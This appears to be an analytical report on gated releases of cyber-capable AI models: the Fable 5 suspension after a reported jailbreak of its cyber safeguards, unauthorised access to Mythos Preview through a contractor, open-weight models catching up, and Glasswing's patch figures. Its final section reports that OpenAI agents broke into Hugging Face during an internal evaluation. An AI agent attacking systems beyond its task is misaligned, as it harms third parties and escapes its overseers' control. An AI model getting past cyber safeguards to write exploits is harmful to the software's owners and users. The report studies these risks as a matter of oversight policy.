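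The 63 days of Mythos Preview did little to test the safeguards that Anthropic was preparing for the public. Glasswing's partners were vetted security teams with permission to use the model's hacking skills, so they had little reason to attack those safeguards. Anthropic learned about the safeguards from paid testers, bug hunters and the customers of its Opus models. A developer has to give some of the public access first, and watch what they do before admitting the rest, to find out how well a gate holds against the public. The browser pilot suggests that this is hard, since attackers may not bother with a product that few people use.

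## How restrictions fail and whether access can be taken back

A gate fails when somebody gets past the block, when the wrong person gets an account, or when another developer offers the same capability without restrictions. It also doesn't prevent harm that a model causes inside the company that built it. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can cut off anyone it catches bypassing the block or using a borrowed account, but it can't recall an exploit the model has already written.

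### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday, the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the model had identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how that Friday went. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official saying the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and wouldn't describe the threat. In Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, David Sacks, an adviser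 to President Trump, alleged that Amodei knew about the bypass and refused to fix it. A Commerce Department letter arrived at 5.21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

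Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). On this view, even a small hole in the safeguards is alarming because Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5. But Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company, which prohibits use of its products from within China.

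Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, argued that recalling models over findings like this one would essentially halt new launches across the industry. Anthropic later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Haiku 4.5, and reported that all eight could produce the same demonstration. If those tests are accurate, the bypass gave an attacker nothing that weaker models didn't already offer.

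That is a strong objection to treating this bypass as an emergency. Anthropic had also said at launch that probably no model could resist jailbreaks completely. A person close to the company told Reuters, in a story carried by Dawn, that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Officials could answer that a bypass reported within three days might be a sign of worse ones, and that they couldn't wait to find out. This would justify a pause of a few days better than one of almost three weeks. Other agencies also did not review the order before it went out, according to S&P Global (2026), although the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls told Congress that it hadn't needed such a review.

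### How the models came back

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June the government withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide.

In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also flagged more of programmers' harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, even though, by Anthropic's own account, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government probably lifted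 the order as much because of Anthropic's promises as because of the classifier. The company had agreed to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to tell them about significant jailbreaks.

The suspension caused users problems beyond the weeks without access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find every internal tool that might call the models, including tools that adopt the newest model automatically. The law firm warned that even switching to Opus 4.8 could require a company to repeat its validation or check its promises to customers. Defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and Glasswing partners outside the approved list were still waiting for it on 30 June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints about blocked biology questions, restricted coding and a cap on subscribers'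 use after Fable 5 returned.

The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide in an evening. Neither Anthropic nor the government could have done this if users had downloaded the weights. The episode also shows that withdrawal is crude when the developer knows little about its users. The government could restore Mythos 5 to a list of organisations because Anthropic knew which organisations had it. Access tiers therefore let a developer suspend one class of user and leave the others alone, a use that their designers may not have had in mind.

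A developer acting on its own has milder options than withdrawing a public model. It could send every request that touches on cybersecurity to an older model while its staff study the bypass. People who use the model for unrelated work, such as accounting, would barely notice. The developer should also search its records for other people who used the same technique. The 30-day retention rule was useful for this because it covered all three days that Fable 5 was on sale.

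Developers also need to agree in advance on how bad a bypass has to be before they act. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

1. How far does it take the attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
2. How many different harmful tasks does it unblock?
3. How little skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
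4. How easily can other people find or obtain it?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first question, which matters most. A public scale might have helped both sides in June by letting them argue about a score instead of each other's motives. The draft commits Anthropic to start work on countermeasures as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak. But it doesn't set a score at which the company would suspend a tier or withdraw a model, which was the point in dispute.

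Anthropic also opened a reward programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and announced a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Outside researchers had found the June bypass, and developers will probably learn of many others from outsiders too.

### Outsiders in Mythos Preview

Anthropic's first vetted release, Mythos Preview, was breached on the day it was announced. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised by Fortune (2026), found that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using the model without permission. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where Anthropic kept the model, drawing on information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

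The group told Bloomberg that it gained access on 7 April, according to Tech Brew (2026). It was still using the model when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later. The Next Web notes that members supported their claims with screenshots and a live demonstration. Members reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks, and the chat existed to gather information about unreleased AI models. Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence of any effect beyond those systems.

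The vetting described earlier wouldn't have caught the intruders, because they never applied for access. Anthropic had checked about 50 organisations and their security, but the intruders came in through one of Anthropic's contractors. Contractors who test a restricted model or label data for it need the same controls as the customers who use it, such as hardware keys and a list of approved network addresses.

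Only about 50 organisations were authorised to use the model, so unfamiliar activity should have stood out, yet the group had access for two weeks. Anthropic's reply suggests that it learned of the breach from Bloomberg. The group had given a reporter a demonstration, which an intelligence service would not have done, so a similar breach by an intelligence service might have gone undetected.

A count of user-days understates how serious this access was, because a few people over two weeks add almost nothing to it. They had a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to sell, with none of the public safeguards. A developer can reduce the danger by matching every session to an approved project and cutting off any unmatched session without waiting to find out whose it is.

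### How long a gate lasts

A gate on one company's model also loses much of its value when attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. Competing closed models appear quickly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's model was the second to complete one of the simulated attacks run by the UK's AISI, after Mythos Preview. AISI dates both models' jumps in capability to April 2026. But OpenAI also gated its model, so the model's release didn't make Anthropic's gate pointless.

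Models with downloadable weights are a bigger problem, because anyone can remove their safeguards and nobody can withdraw the models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

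The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from technical novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The upper figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in the simulation as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and they lack the active defenders that a real attacker would face.

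With a lag of four to seven months, counted from 7 April, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November. AISI warned against such projections because the models it compared predated the April jump. A later test supports the warning. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, The Decoder reported. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploits.

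Attackers may also care about price. AISI estimated that one long run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did worse on that test, but someone attacking thousands of poorly defended targets might still prefer it.

A developer can't do much to stop other companies from catching up. It can treat the restriction as temporary, track how open-weight models perform on tests, and reconsider blocking a capability once a freely available model has it. By then the block mostly inconveniences defenders. Above all, the developer can help people repair their software while it is still ahead of other companies.

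### What Glasswing found and what got fixed

Supporters of gates reply that a few months is long enough if defenders use it well. Project Glasswing is the best test of this. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic based the figure on a survey of some partners and thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. The figure counts only flaws found, so outsiders can't tell from it how many the partners repaired.

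There is a fuller record for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
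| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to them. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without review by an outside firm, so some will turn out to be wrong.

In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported by then. Anthropic said at the time that it was early in the usual 90-day disclosure period and that it expected many more patches soon. It also conceded that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. Nearly six months later, the 90-day period is a much weaker explanation, although many of the reports are recent.

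*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives an even lower number, counting only 217 fixes in the ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity had already noticed the mismatch in September, when he found 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). In June, the security writer Schneier had complained that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

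The complaint about the data is fair, since Anthropic controls both counts and they should agree. But the figure of 217 comes from a ledger that covers Anthropic's open-source scanning and leaves out most of what partners do to their own code. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) might lead a reader to take 217 as the total for Glasswing, but Mozilla alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

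Large companies seem able to repair software at the new pace. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November and more than 5,100 in the year so far, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Microsoft is a Glasswing partner, but it isn't clear how many of the fixes came from Mythos models rather than other AI tools. Whichever tools it uses, a company with paid engineers and automatic updates can fix many vulnerabilities in seven months.

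Volunteer maintainers can't patch vulnerabilities as fast as Anthropic reports them. The dashboard's total rose from 421 patches to 629 in roughly two months, or about 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the other 4,458 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them by November, and the company keeps finding more. They won't need to fix them all, though. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Garrity found that Claude considered 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. VulnCheck also knew of only two vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited among the 442 credited to Anthropic.

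A patch protects only those who install it, and attackers are getting faster at using patches to find the flaws they fix. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported Google's finding that at least one criminal operation no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. A hospital that takes a month to install updates may be in more danger just after a patch comes out than before.

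So a few months is enough for the owners of well-funded software but too short for much of the code that everyone shares. Anthropic's spending reflects the same imbalance. At the start of Glasswing, it committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. In August, it added $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers secure their software. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but a maintainer still has to find time to check it. Paying maintainers for their time would do more to ease the shortage that Anthropic has identified.

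### Harm without a customer

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. No restriction on users, such as vetting, classifiers on their requests or a cap on the size of a preview, could have prevented this, because no user was involved. Exposure measured in customers' user-days would have been zero. Keeping the model off the market would not have helped either, since developers run their most capable systems internally before release, often with the safeguards off. Evidence of such a failure appears in the developer's own logs or in the victim's. The developer has to confine the agents it tests, watch them while they run, and be able to stop them, whether or not it ever sells the model.
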